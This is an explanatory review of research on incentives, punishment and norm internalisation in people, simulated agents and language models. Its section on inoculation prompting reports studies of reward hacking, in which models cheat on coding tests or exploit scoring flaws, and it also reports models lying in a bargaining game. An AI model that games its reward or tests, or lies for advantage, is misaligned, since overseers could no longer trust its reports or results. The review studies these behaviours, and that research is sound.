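*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found that promising payment made almost no difference to models' accuracy on tasks with objectively correct answers. The study tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and transcribing distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Average accuracy was 68.1 per cent when the instructions said there was no payment and 68.6 per cent when they promised $0.50 per correct answer.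 Telling the model that it was a human participant made no difference either.

Some of the significance values printed in the paper exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, but the near-identical averages don't depend on them. The test left limited room for extra effort to matter, because the models already got every addition problem right without an incentive, and the researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens and marked longer answers wrong. The estimates also can't rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

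Belotti and colleagues go further and argue that language models cannot adjust their effort, because each query triggers a fixed computational process. That can't be generally true, since a model can write a longer or more careful answer, and reasoning models vary in how much they write before answering. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), a direct appeal to work hard produced clearly better writing. The experiment also tested outcomes that the models seemed to prefer.

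The researchers first had each of seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or funding different policies. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. The larger the difference between two utilities, the more likely the model should be to choose the outcome with the higher one. These utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were consistent.

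The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. Their instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models compared pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had offered. If an incentive made no difference, each side should win half the comparisons, excluding ties.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the text from the side named first |
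|---|---|
| A highly preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to work hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes had no reliable effect, although the test could detect better and worse writing. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. Zhou and Ackerman call this a utility-behaviour gap, meaning that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working any harder to bring about the ones it prefers. The direct appeal did improve the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models, and they say incentives might matter in other settings.

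This gap weakens the case for crowding out by the usual route, where an incentive matters to the agent and displaces another motive. But an incentive could still affect the agent through its meaning. Some people do worse for a tiny payment than for none, and meaning could matter even more to a language model. Models wrote worse when success would have funded something objectionable, which supports this possibility. A promise of money might likewise change a model's response by suggesting that the request is a commercial transaction, whether or not the model wants the money.

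### Penalties that count and penalties that are only mentioned

No one was going to pay these models, and the promises had no consequences within the experiments. A penalty inside a game is different from these promises if the program actually deducts it from the agent's score. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) included both kinds of incentive in their study of six models, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*.

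In a bargaining game, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. An agent could get more by exaggerating, but the program deducted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for a false claim. The 250 penalty exceeded the whole prize, so no agent could gain by lying. The instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and the size of the penalty affected lying about twice as much as they did. In a public goods game among six villagers, where the incentive was only restated in words, the instructions affected free-riding about three times as much as the incentive did.

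This fits the idea that agents respond more to a penalty that changes their score. But bargaining and contributing differ in many other ways, and Zaman and colleagues did not run the same game with both kinds of incentive. Even a real deduction doesn't always change behavior much. In the bargaining game, five models lied less as the penalty rose, but Llama, the only model in the study that wasn't a reasoning model, hardly reacted.

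Researchers studying crowding out need an incentive that affects behaviour, because they can't learn much from removing one that never did.

### What training rewards teach a model

An incentive used in training could have a lasting effect, unlike a promise in a prompt. The nearest evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method for stopping a model from learning a bad habit. Developers train the model on examples of the habit with an instruction that asks for it. The model then shows the habit less often when the instruction is absent. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its scoring. Anthropic has also used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

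Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model of why this works. In a simple version,

habit after training = original level + k × (trained level − level the instruction alone produces)

The original level and the result both refer to behaviour without the instruction, and k is the share of the training effect that carries over to that situation. Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of coding tests, but on 60 per cent if told to, and that training rewards cheating until the rate is 80 per cent. Training without the instruction raises the rate from 1 to 80 per cent. Training with the instruction raises it by only 20 points, from 60 to 80 per cent, so even if the full increase carries over, the model cheats on just 21 per cent of tests without the instruction.

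Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly suggest that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to acquire the habit in general. Their experiments used supervised training on examples, without rewards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the process as "explaining away": the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so rewarding it doesn't have to strengthen a general tendency.

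This resembles overjustification in people, because a visible instruction can account for a model's behaviour much as a promised certificate can account for a child's drawing. However, these papers explain the effect through probabilities and optimisation, which do not require the model to believe anything about its own motives. The children also lost some of their existing interest in drawing, whereas inoculation prevents a model from developing a habit it barely had.

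The same formula suggests a risk in training models to follow norms. Suppose a model contributes to a common fund in half of all cases, and in 90 per cent if its instructions mention a fine. A developer then trains it to contribute in 95 per cent of cases. If the instructions mention the fine throughout training, the model's compliance when no fine is mentioned rises to 55 per cent at most. If they never mention it, that compliance rises to 95 per cent. The model trained with the fine learns little about complying without one, though it doesn't lose any motivation it already had. This prediction goes beyond the experiments, which concerned unwanted traits.

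Inoculation has weaknesses that limit the analogy. Africa and Holmes note that it has given only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The habit may also remain after training. When they trained models with a refined version of the method and then typed the original instruction, between 12 and 32 per cent of answers were misaligned in the cases that allowed a fair test. They also cite evidence that a sentence resembling the instruction can bring the habit back even if it means the opposite. A model trained to comply under fines might therefore respond differently to a notice that "the fine no longer applies" than to no notice at all.

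### A test that withdraws the incentive

To find out whether incentives crowd out anything in a language model, researchers would need to measure its behaviour before, during and after an incentive, and compare it with that of a group that never received one. A repeated public goods game with fines would suit this. The program should actually deduct the fines, and the agents should contribute a moderate amount at first, since a model that already contributes nearly everything has little room to respond.

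| Group | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No fine | No fine | No fine |
| Fined | No fine | Fine for withholding tokens | No fine |
| Matched history | No fine | No fine, but the record shows a fined agent's contributions | No fine |

The control group is needed because contributions may change without any incentive. Suppose both groups start at 12 tokens, the fine raises contributions to 18, and the control group drifts down to 10 by the final rounds. If the fined agents also end at 10, only their extra compliance has been extinguished, although comparing them with their own starting level would suggest a loss of 2 tokens. If they ended at 7, that would look like crowding out, and 14 would mean that some of the gain had lasted.

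The third group deals with a problem specific to language models, which tend to continue patterns in their context. Agents that contributed 18 tokens under the fine may go on contributing because their record shows high contributions. Giving other agents the same record without mentioning a fine would separate the record's influence from the fine's effect. Starting a fresh conversation after round 20 would also test this, because any lasting effect should then disappear.

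To study lasting changes, researchers would have to train some copies of a model with the fine and others without it, then continue training all of them without it. They should test the copies in situations that don't mention fines, and for long enough to detect slow extinction. The copies should also have had similar practice at contributing, for the same reason that the curious agent needs a comparison group with equal experience of room A.

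If compliance did fall below the control group's, researchers could look for the cause by varying who imposed the fine. People held back more when another person chose to control them than when the experiment's rules imposed the control. A similar difference in language models would suggest that they respond to what a fine implies about the enforcer. It could also mean that they had learnt the pattern from text, since the lesson of the day-care study is widely repeated. Researchers could check this by repeating the test in an invented setting with unfamiliar names and currencies. If the drop appeared only in stories about late parents, the model would probably be reproducing a familiar account of human behaviour.

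## What changes when a punishment also states the norm?

How people respond to a penalty depends partly on what they infer from it, and they have less to guess if the enforcer tells them which norm they broke. Students who could combine a penalty with a message stating the norm contributed more to a common fund than students who could only penalise each other, and they punished much less. Simulated agents show the same pattern, but largely because their designers made them respond more strongly to penalties that mention the norm.

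### Bare and norm-signalling punishment

*Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) uses "punishment" only for bare punishment and calls norm-signalling punishment "sanction". In this account, the punisher also uses the message to ask the target to comply in future, and onlookers may receive it too. A bare punishment can convey the norm by accident if the target guesses the reason, so the two kinds overlap in real life. The researchers built a simulation to separate them.

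They expected norm-signalling punishment to work better because it raises norm salience, which is how active and important an agent takes a norm to be in its group. Psychologists have found that even people committed to a norm may not follow it unless something draws their attention to it. A fine with an explanation draws attention to the norm more reliably than a fine alone.

### How the simulated agents decide

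The agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, in which defecting against a cooperator gains 2. An agent that cooperated can then penalise a partner that defected. It adds a normative message to the punishment only if it has itself recognised a norm of cooperation.

To recognise the norm, an agent must hear at least two messages telling it not to exploit others, from agents that cooperate before they punish. It must also observe ten acts that comply with the norm or defend it. The researchers gave some agents the norm at the start, with a salience of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that they could send the first messages.

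Two drives determine how likely an agent is to cooperate. The self-interested drive follows its payoffs:

new drive = old drive + O × (latest reward − previous reward) ÷ (highest reward − lowest reward)

Here O is +1 if the agent has just cooperated and −1 if it has just defected. Suppose an agent earned 3 in the last round. In this round it earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator, but a punisher takes away 5, leaving it with 0. If rewards can range from −4 to 5, its drive to cooperate rises by 3/9, or about 0.33. Both kinds of punishment have this effect.

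The other drive, the normative one, rises with salience. After each round, the agent updates salience from what it has done and seen:

new salience = old salience + (sum of weighted cues) ÷ (α × φ)

where α is the agent's number of neighbours and φ is a constant that keeps salience between 0 and 1. As an example, take an agent that has ten neighbours and cooperates. Seven neighbours cooperate as well and three defect. The table sets φ to 3 and compares what happens if nobody punishes the defectors with what happens if other agents punish two of them.

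| Cue | Weight | No punishment | Two bare punishments | Two norm-signalling punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cooperation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Seven cooperating neighbours | 0.33 each | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Unpunished defectors | −0.66 each | −1.98 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Bare punishments | 0.33 each | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Norm-signalling punishments | 0.99 each | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Sum | | 1.32 | 3.30 | 4.62 |
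| Change in salience | | +0.044 | +0.110 | +0.154 |

Salience would rise from 0.5 to 0.61 after the bare punishments and to about 0.65 after the norm-signalling ones. A message without a penalty counts 0.99 toward salience, the same as a norm-signalling punishment. If the agent had defected, its own act would have counted −0.99.

The two kinds of punishment differ less, proportionally, than their weights suggest. Either kind also stops a defector from counting as unpunished, so a bare punishment raises the sum by 0.99 and a norm-signalling one by 1.65. Salience also rises without any punishment when more than two thirds of an agent's neighbours cooperate, if the agent's own act is left out of the sum. Once compliance is that common, the norm can sustain itself for a while without enforcement.

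### Cheaper enforcement and lasting cooperation

When a penalty took 5 from the defector, both bare punishment and norm-signalling punishment established cooperation. When it took only 3, bare punishment failed, but norm-signalling punishment still succeeded if at least ten agents knew the norm at the start.

Villatoro and colleagues point out that a penalty of 3 already makes cooperating more profitable than defecting, but this is true only for defectors that are actually punished. In a closely related simulation, described in Andrighetto and Villatoro's *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, agents began by punishing with a probability of one half. At that rate, as calculated earlier, a penalty must exceed 4 to deter defection against a cooperator. If both simulations used the same starting probability, bare punishment at 3 failed because the penalty was too small to deter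 defection, and the normative drive made up the difference.

The researchers also let agents adapt the penalty. It rose by 0.1 when defectors were numerous and not declining, and otherwise fell by 0.1. The table gives averages per time step. The social cost is the number of punishments multiplied by the average penalty.

| Enforcement | Bare punishments | Norm-signalling punishments | Average penalty | Social cost |
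|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, fixed penalty | 4.87 | 0 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Bare, adaptive penalty | 2.11 | 0 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Norm-signalling, fixed penalty | 0.34 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Norm-signalling, adaptive penalty | 0.29 | 0.87 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

The paper's text gives the saving from norm-signalling punishment with fixed penalties as 32 per cent, but the table implies that costs fell to about 32 per cent of their former level, a saving of roughly 68 per cent. For adaptive penalties, the text gives savings of 66 per cent for bare punishment and 56 per cent for norm-signalling punishment, both about ten points higher than the table implies.

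Adaptive penalties reduced the number of bare punishments but not their average size. As defectors became rarer, agents lowered the penalty until defecting was worthwhile again, and then had to raise it. Agents for whom the norm was salient had a second reason to cooperate, so the penalty could stay lower.

After 5,000 steps, the researchers added between 10 and 500 new free-riders. Cooperation remained high even with 200 of them under norm-signalling punishment, but collapsed with 100 under bare punishment. In an experiment closer to the withdrawal tests discussed earlier, Andrighetto and Villatoro switched off all enforcement at step 600. Agents that had experienced norm-signalling punishment continued to comply for longer, which could give a designer time to repair a broken enforcement system.

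The tables make the cost reduction from norm-signalling punishment look much more certain than it is. In Andrighetto and Villatoro's version, it cut total costs by only 17 per cent, from 62,300 to 51,515. With a penalty of 3, it also needed at least 70 norm-holders among 100 agents instead of 10. Two similar programs gave such different results that neither figure is a good estimate for any real system.

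### What the weights decide in advance

The main assumption behind these results is that a norm-signalling punishment raises salience by 0.99 and a bare one by 0.33. Because the normative drive rises with salience, these weights guarantee that norm-signalling punishment has an advantage. The simulation can show how that advantage accumulates and interacts with penalties, but it can't show that stating a norm matters.

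The weights have some empirical basis, although the researchers describe it inconsistently. Villatoro and colleagues report that they tuned the weights using data from experiments with people, while Andrighetto and Villatoro take them from a 1990 study of littering by Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren. Either way, the weights describe how people respond. A designer can give the same weights to a program, but cannot assume that a language model trained by someone else has them.

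The two kinds of punishment also differ in when agents use them, not only in whether they state the norm. Agents that use bare punishment become less inclined to punish as the number of defectors rises, while those that use norm-signalling punishment become more inclined to punish as the norm's salience rises. If 100 free-riders suddenly arrive, bare punishers are therefore discouraged when punishment is most needed. Some of the resilience that Villatoro and colleagues attribute to the norm may come from norm-signalling agents continuing to punish. Testing this would require both groups of agents to follow the same rule for when to punish.

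The agents in the simulation do not consider their own losses when deciding whether to punish in future. This design avoids second-order free-riding, because no agent has a reason to leave punishment to others.

Every punishment in the formula raises salience, and only the agent's own violations and unpunished violations lower it. A fine can't teach these agents that they can pay to be late or that the enforcer distrusts them, so the model cannot produce crowding out of intrinsic motivation. Giving bare punishment a negative weight would change this only if the weight were below −0.66. An unpunished defector already counts −0.66, so with a negative weight closer to zero, punishing a defector would still reduce salience less than ignoring it.

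### Messages and penalties among students

In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested whether people respond better to a penalty that comes with a norm. They had 144 students in Valencia play a four-player public goods game for 30 rounds in fixed groups. In the first ten and last ten rounds, the students could only contribute. In the middle ten, 12 groups could also punish, 12 could send messages and 12 could do both. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and targets learnt which player had punished them.

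Each message specified how many tokens the recipient should contribute and gave one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was what one should do, or there would otherwise be consequences. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| What players could do in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send messages | 8.3 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Punish | 6.3 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
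| Do both | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.1 |

Players who could both punish and state the norm contributed most and rarely needed to punish. They assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 among players who could only punish. As a result, they earned 31 per cent more in rounds 11 to 20. Only they earned significantly more in those rounds than in the first ten.

The messages seem to have established what players should do, and the possibility of punishment helped to keep them doing it. In rounds 11 to 15, groups with messages alone contributed about as much as groups with both messages and penalties. Contributions in the message-only groups then declined, apparently because players saw that others could ignore the messages without consequences.

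With only 12 groups per condition, the evidence is moderate. The difference among the three conditions in rounds 16 to 20 has a p-value of 0.07, which many researchers would not call significant. Comparing both tools with punishment alone over rounds 11 to 20 gives a p-value of 0.048.

The last ten rounds are the most relevant to motivation, because by then nobody could punish or send messages. Compared with their own first ten rounds, groups that had only punished contributed 2.5 tokens less, groups that had only sent messages contributed 3.3 less, and groups that had done both contributed 0.9 more. The drop after punishment alone might reflect crowding out, but contributions in such games usually decline anyway, and the message-only groups fell even further. No control group played all 30 rounds without punishment or messages, so the experiment can't show whether punishment alone caused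 any of the drop. The result for groups that had used both is more informative, because some compliance outlasted the enforcement despite the usual decline.

It is less clear which part of the message mattered. Besides hearing that they had broken a norm, the students learnt how many tokens others wanted, which helps a group agree on an amount, and some messages threatened consequences. Threats probably weren't the main influence, because players with both tools relied mostly on the argument that everyone would be better off. To isolate the effect of the norm, researchers could give all groups the same target amount but describe it as an obligation in only some of them.

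Earlier experiments agree only in part. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Noussair and Tucker in which players could fine each other and also assign points of disapproval. Using both raised cooperation more than using either alone, but the cost of punishing still reduced group earnings. The points expressed disapproval without specifying what the target should have done. In a 2010 experiment by Janssen and colleagues, cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment, the opposite of the result in Valencia. Their subjects could talk extensively and choose their own fines, so they may have reached agreements that did not depend on penalties.

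The punisher's motive can also affect what a punishment conveys. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that when outsiders earned money by punishing, their targets later contributed less to others. They argue that a profit motive weakens the signal a punishment sends about social norms. The salience formula cannot represent this, because it gives a punishment the same weight regardless of who imposes it or why. A platform that pays agents for each violation they penalise might undermine the message that accompanies the penalty, at least among people.

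Andrighetto and colleagues also ran their experiment with simulated agents that gave equal weight to self-interest and the norm. The agents reproduced the main pattern, although their cooperation declined faster than the students' after round 20. Salience could therefore explain the students' behaviour, but the simulation is not strong evidence that it does, because the researchers had calibrated the salience settings on existing data. *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies* (Villatoro Segura, 2011) also reports that experiments on punishment had suggested the hypothesis before he built it into the agents.

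### Following a norm as an end in itself

Agents that keep complying after enforcement ends may have internalised the norm, but they may also be acting out of habit or reasonably expecting others to keep cooperating. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, tried to define internalisation precisely enough to program it.

One account distinguishes three levels of norm internalisation. At the shallowest, the agent still recognises the norm as a norm, but enforces it on itself through feelings such as guilt instead of complying for rewards or to avoid penalties. At the intermediate level, the norm becomes a personal goal. For example, someone who gave up meat for ethical reasons may come to dislike the taste and avoid it for that reason alone. At the deepest level, the agent complies automatically, as a driver brakes at a red light.

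Their agent, EMIL-I-A (short for EMIL Internalizer Agent), implements only the first level. It has modules for recognising norms, tracking their salience, internalising them and dealing with emergencies. Before it internalises a norm, it complies only if it thinks that punishment is sufficiently likely. It internalises the norm when two conditions hold:

- the norm's salience has reached its maximum of 1;
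- the agent has made the same decision at least ten times in a row.

From then on, the agent complies without calculating whether compliance pays. In people, overjustification would lead us to expect the reverse, since someone who has complied ten times to avoid a fine might conclude that the fine is her only reason. In EMIL-I-A, ten decisions made to avoid punishment count as much towards internalisation as ten made for any other reason. The program is therefore built so that incentives can build motivation but cannot weaken it.

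Internalisation is also reversible. The agent keeps tracking the norm's salience, and gives up the norm if its salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has higher salience. Read literally, this rule means an agent with only one norm would never give it up, even if nobody else followed it. The researchers required a rival so that agents would not keep switching between two norms of similar salience. They acknowledge that the conditions need testing with people.

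It is debatable whether this amounts to following a norm as an end in itself. The program stops comparing payoffs and executes a stored action, which resembles the automatic third level more than the first, and nothing in it represents caring about the norm. But its compliance no longer depends on the current penalty, which is what a designer would usually want.

### Internalisers in a simulated market

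The researchers tested the agents in a market where 50 of them offered each other services such as storage or computing time. Providing a service occupies the provider for a while, so purely self-interested agents use other agents' services and never share their own. One norm was to always share, and a rival norm was to share only while able to guarantee high quality. Punishing a violator reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 4.

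Agents generally internalised whichever norm suited the conditions. In the most demanding test, providers could at first serve any number of clients. At step 2,000, their capacity dropped to three clients and agents switched to the quality norm. They returned to the norm of always sharing after step 5,000, when clients began to accept low quality, and switched back to the quality norm after step 15,000, when clients wanted high quality again. But when capacity was limited and clients wanted high quality throughout, agents that internalised the quality norm generally remained a minority. Sharing a good service complied with both norms, so the norm of always sharing stayed salient too.

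Villatoro and colleagues then mixed internalisers with simple reinforcement learners that considered only their payoffs. The share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of internalisers. This shows that the whole design helps, but not that internalisation in particular does, because the internalisers also already knew both norms and ignored how punishing reduced their own payoffs, while the learners knew no norms and never punished anyone. A fairer comparison would use the same EMIL-I-A agents with only the internalisation module switched off.

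The design depends on some agents knowing the norms at the start. When none did, no agent ever recognised them, but informing 10 per cent of the population was enough to spread them. The design also assumes that all messages are understandable and truthful. A real group would need some protection against agents that announce norms to suit themselves, much as Ye and Steinhardt's agents reported innocent competitors.

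Justified exceptions can also weaken a norm. An EMIL-I-A agent can break an internalised norm in an emergency, as a driver would to make way for an ambulance. But agents that see this count it as an unpunished violation, which lowers the norm's salience. If emergencies are frequent, agents go back to calculating whether compliance benefits them. A designer could prevent this by having agents also announce the emergency, so that observers don't mistake the exception for a violation.

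The researchers suggested that internalising a norm would save agents calculation time, but they concede that their experiments did not test this. Any saving can only be partial, because the agents still have to monitor the norm's salience.

### A minority that follows the majority

In the market, more internalisers meant more successful transactions. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) asked whether a few internalisers could improve everyone else's behaviour. It defines internalisation differently, as a tendency to do what most of the group does even at a personal loss. Such an agent will cooperate if most of its group does, but has no norm of cooperation to follow in a group of free-riders.

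Agents in their simulation play a public goods game in which cooperating costs c. Members whom nobody catches defecting share the benefits equally. Being caught therefore means losing one's share, a punishment that costs the punisher nothing. In each round, every agent has a randomly drawn chance of being observed, which it knows in advance. On average, half of all acts go unobserved. Apart from occasional errors, an agent cooperates if

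chance of being observed × average share ≥ (1 − π) × c

where the average share is the one from the previous round and π measures the agent's propensity to cooperate. An agent with a π of 0 only compares expected payoffs, and one with a π of 1 always cooperates. An internaliser's π moves towards 1 while most of its group cooperates and towards 0 otherwise. Because all chances of being observed are equally likely, the formula gives the following rates of cooperation.

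| Average share | Payoff-maximiser (π = 0) | Partly internalised (π = 0.5) | Fully internalised (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to c | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 × c | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 × c | 67% | 83% | 100% |

Internalisers can influence selfish agents without persuading or punishing anyone. When internalisers cooperate, they increase the share that a defector stands to lose, so even a payoff-maximiser cooperates more often.

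The agents also evolved. Those with higher payoffs were more likely to survive and reproduce, and more successful groups displaced others. Odouard and colleagues compared populations that started with 2 per cent internalisers to populations that started with 2 per cent unconditional cooperators. They did this in two quite different models, one with groups of fixed size and the other with groups that competed for territory.

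Internalisers increased cooperation only when its benefit was roughly 3 to 3.5 times its cost. At lower ratios there was little cooperation even with them, and at higher ratios it was common without them. In most cases within that range, they at least doubled the cooperation that was not due to error. At the ratios where they increased cooperation most, they made up only about 10 per cent of the population on average, and most of the increase came from other agents.

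Internalisers also helped preserve cooperation once it had developed. In the model with fixed groups, highly cooperative groups with more than 20 per cent internalisers stayed highly cooperative from one period to the next 96 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those with fewer. The same conformity made uncooperative groups slightly harder to change. Internalisers increased cooperation overall because they made groups more different from one another, and the more cooperative groups then spread.

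Odouard and colleagues found that internalisers became less common once their group was very cooperative. Payoff-maximisers in such a group leave more offspring because they keep the payoff that internalisers give up by cooperating when nobody is watching. Vengefulness declines in a similar way in Axelrod's model, and in both cases a designer who controls all the agents could prevent the decline by fixing their traits. Otherwise, internalisers may disappear unless whole groups also compete with each other. In Odouard and colleagues' model, internalisers had an effect only when there was both competition between groups and a threat of punishment.

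## Can emotions or built-in values replace material sanctions?

Someone who punishes a violator usually has to give something up to do it, and a fine deters only if somebody notices the violation. In people, emotions and values can avoid these problems, because an angry look takes almost no effort and people can feel guilty even when nobody saw what they did. Researchers have programmed simple versions of both into artificial agents. In simulations, groups of these agents comply and cooperate well when every member has the same honest design. But selfish agents can exploit them, and an agent that expresses remorse may still defect afterward.

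### Anger, shame and the fear of both

*My Agents Love to Conform*, a paper by von Scheve, Moldt and colleagues in SSAISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), explains how emotions enforce norms among people. Someone who sees a violation shows contempt or disgust, which is itself a sanction. Violators then punish themselves by feeling shame, guilt or embarrassment. Because people expect both reactions, fear of them can prevent the violation.

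On this account, a fine works partly by expressing emotion. Following the social theorist Jon Elster, von Scheve and colleagues argue that the punisher's loss matters more than the violator's. A punisher who accepts a heavy loss shows strong disapproval, which makes the violator feel more ashamed. This fits the finding by Balliet and colleagues that incentives work better when the giver loses something by providing them. It also suggests that anger will be a weaker sanction than a fine if the punisher loses nothing by expressing it.

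An observer's contempt adds to the penalty F in the deterrence condition, but it still depends on the chance p that somebody sees the violation. Guilt doesn't depend on p, because violators know what they have done.

Argente and colleagues proposed an agent architecture based on similar ideas in a 2020 viewpoint paper. As described in *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021), the architecture links emotions and norms in four ways. Emotions affect an agent's reasoning about whether to comply, and complying or violating produces new emotions. Agents also use emotions to enforce norms on each other, and the emotions they anticipate encourage them to comply and to internalise the norm. According to *Noe*, the 2020 paper did not test any of this.

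### People who can complain punish less

If people punish partly to show anger, they should punish less when they can show it another way. *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior* (Xiao and Houser, 2005) tested this with 296 students who played the ultimatum game in pairs. One student, the proposer, suggests how to split $20, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an offer of $4 costs the responder $4 and the proposer $16. In 86 of the 148 pairs, the responder could send the proposer a written message with the decision.

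Responders who could not send messages rejected 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less (60 per cent). Those who could send messages rejected 6 of 19 (32 per cent), and 15 of those 19 wrote something that independent readers classed as negative. One accepted and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" The difference in rejection rates has a p-value of 0.04 in a one-tailed test and would have one of about 0.08 in a two-tailed test, so the evidence is suggestive.

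Messages may have satisfied the responders, but they also made unfair offers more profitable. When the offer was exactly $4, responders rejected 7 of 14 without messages and 3 of 15 with them. A proposer who tried to keep $16 therefore earned an average of $8 without messages and $12.80 with them, while an equal split always earned $10. Unless proposers minded the angry notes, messages weakened deterrence. Xiao and Houser told proposers about the messages in advance, and their offers did not differ significantly from those made without messages. Each pair played only once, so the experiment can't show whether an angry message improves a person's later behaviour.

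Later experiments found a much smaller effect. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, had 203 people play a prisoner's dilemma in one experiment and 1,681 in another. A program controlled their partners, half of whom defected. After each round, participants could pay to punish the partner, and some first told the partner how they felt. Sharing their feelings slightly reduced cooperators' punishment of defectors in both experiments, with effect sizes of 0.04 and 0.01, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

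In the second experiment, another group recorded their feelings privately, and this did not reduce cooperators' punishment of defectors. People therefore seem to punish partly to communicate with the other person, not just to vent. Focusing on feelings also had drawbacks. People who communicated or recorded their emotions cooperated less than those who did neither, and those who had defected themselves punished other defectors more.

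*How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments* reports that people were more willing to cooperate with a violator who looked ashamed than with one whose face was neutral. They were just as willing to cooperate with a violator who looked sad as with one who looked ashamed. The violator's expression did not significantly change how much they wanted to punish. Visible shame may therefore help a violator regain partners without reducing the punishment.

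### Language models that report outrage

Emotion seems to have the opposite effect on punishment in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 4,068 agents running on four language models with 1,159 people. An allocator divided 30 points between itself and a receiver. An observer with 10 points could then give up a required number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the allocator's earnings to zero. Some observers first rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how aroused, on scales from −100 to 100.

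Observers who rated their emotions punished more. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. The observers reported their feelings to the experimenter, not to the allocator, so this result doesn't contradict Xiao and Houser. It also fits Philippsen and colleagues' finding that only emotions communicated to the offender can replace punishment. An experiment that let language-model agents send their complaints to the offender would be a closer parallel to Xiao and Houser's.

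The models also punished more often than people did and were generally less sensitive to the price of punishing. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models punished a split of 16 to 14 nearly as often as one of 20 to 10. Such enforcers would rarely leave punishment to others, but they would waste resources on trivial violations. A designer also can't count on frequent punishment in every setting, since GPT-4o hardly ever punished in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

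Liu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that emotion guides the models' moral decisions. A simpler explanation is that after a model rates an unfair split at −80, its context contains a harsh judgement, and punishment is a natural continuation. Either way, one extra question in the prompt changed how much these models punished. All four models are now old, so newer ones may react differently.

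### Emotional agents in a queue

*Noe* is the name of both the paper by Tzeng and colleagues and the agent it describes, which they tested in a simulated food shop. The shop serves eight customers at a time, and 400 agents travel between it and their homes. An agent's health starts at no more than 100 and falls by 1 at every step unless it eats, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero. The norm is to wait in line. At each step, a Noe agent goes through the following loop:

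1. It observes its surroundings, including the emotions that other agents express.
2. It sets out to get food if its health is below 80 per cent, and otherwise wanders.
3. It estimates the result of each available action, such as waiting or jumping the queue. If the norm applies, it multiplies this estimate by an "amplifier" that depends on the emotions around it.
4. It takes the action with the best result, and then has a positive or neutral emotion if it complied and a negative or neutral one if it violated the norm.
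5. Agents that saw what it did express positive emotion if it waited and negative emotion if it jumped the queue.

Each emotion is a number that lasts two steps and falls by 1 per step, and emotions can add up. An agent gets 1 point for complying and receiving a positive emotion, −1 for violating and receiving a negative one, and −500 for dying.

The experiment compared four societies over 3,000 steps, with ten runs of each. Obedient agents always wait, and anarchic agents jump the queue whenever they can't get food. Agents in the sanctioning society reward and punish each other directly, without emotions, and learn from experience. Noe agents use emotions and estimate the consequences of their actions.

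| Society | Compliance | Deaths | Average health | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 100% (by design) | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

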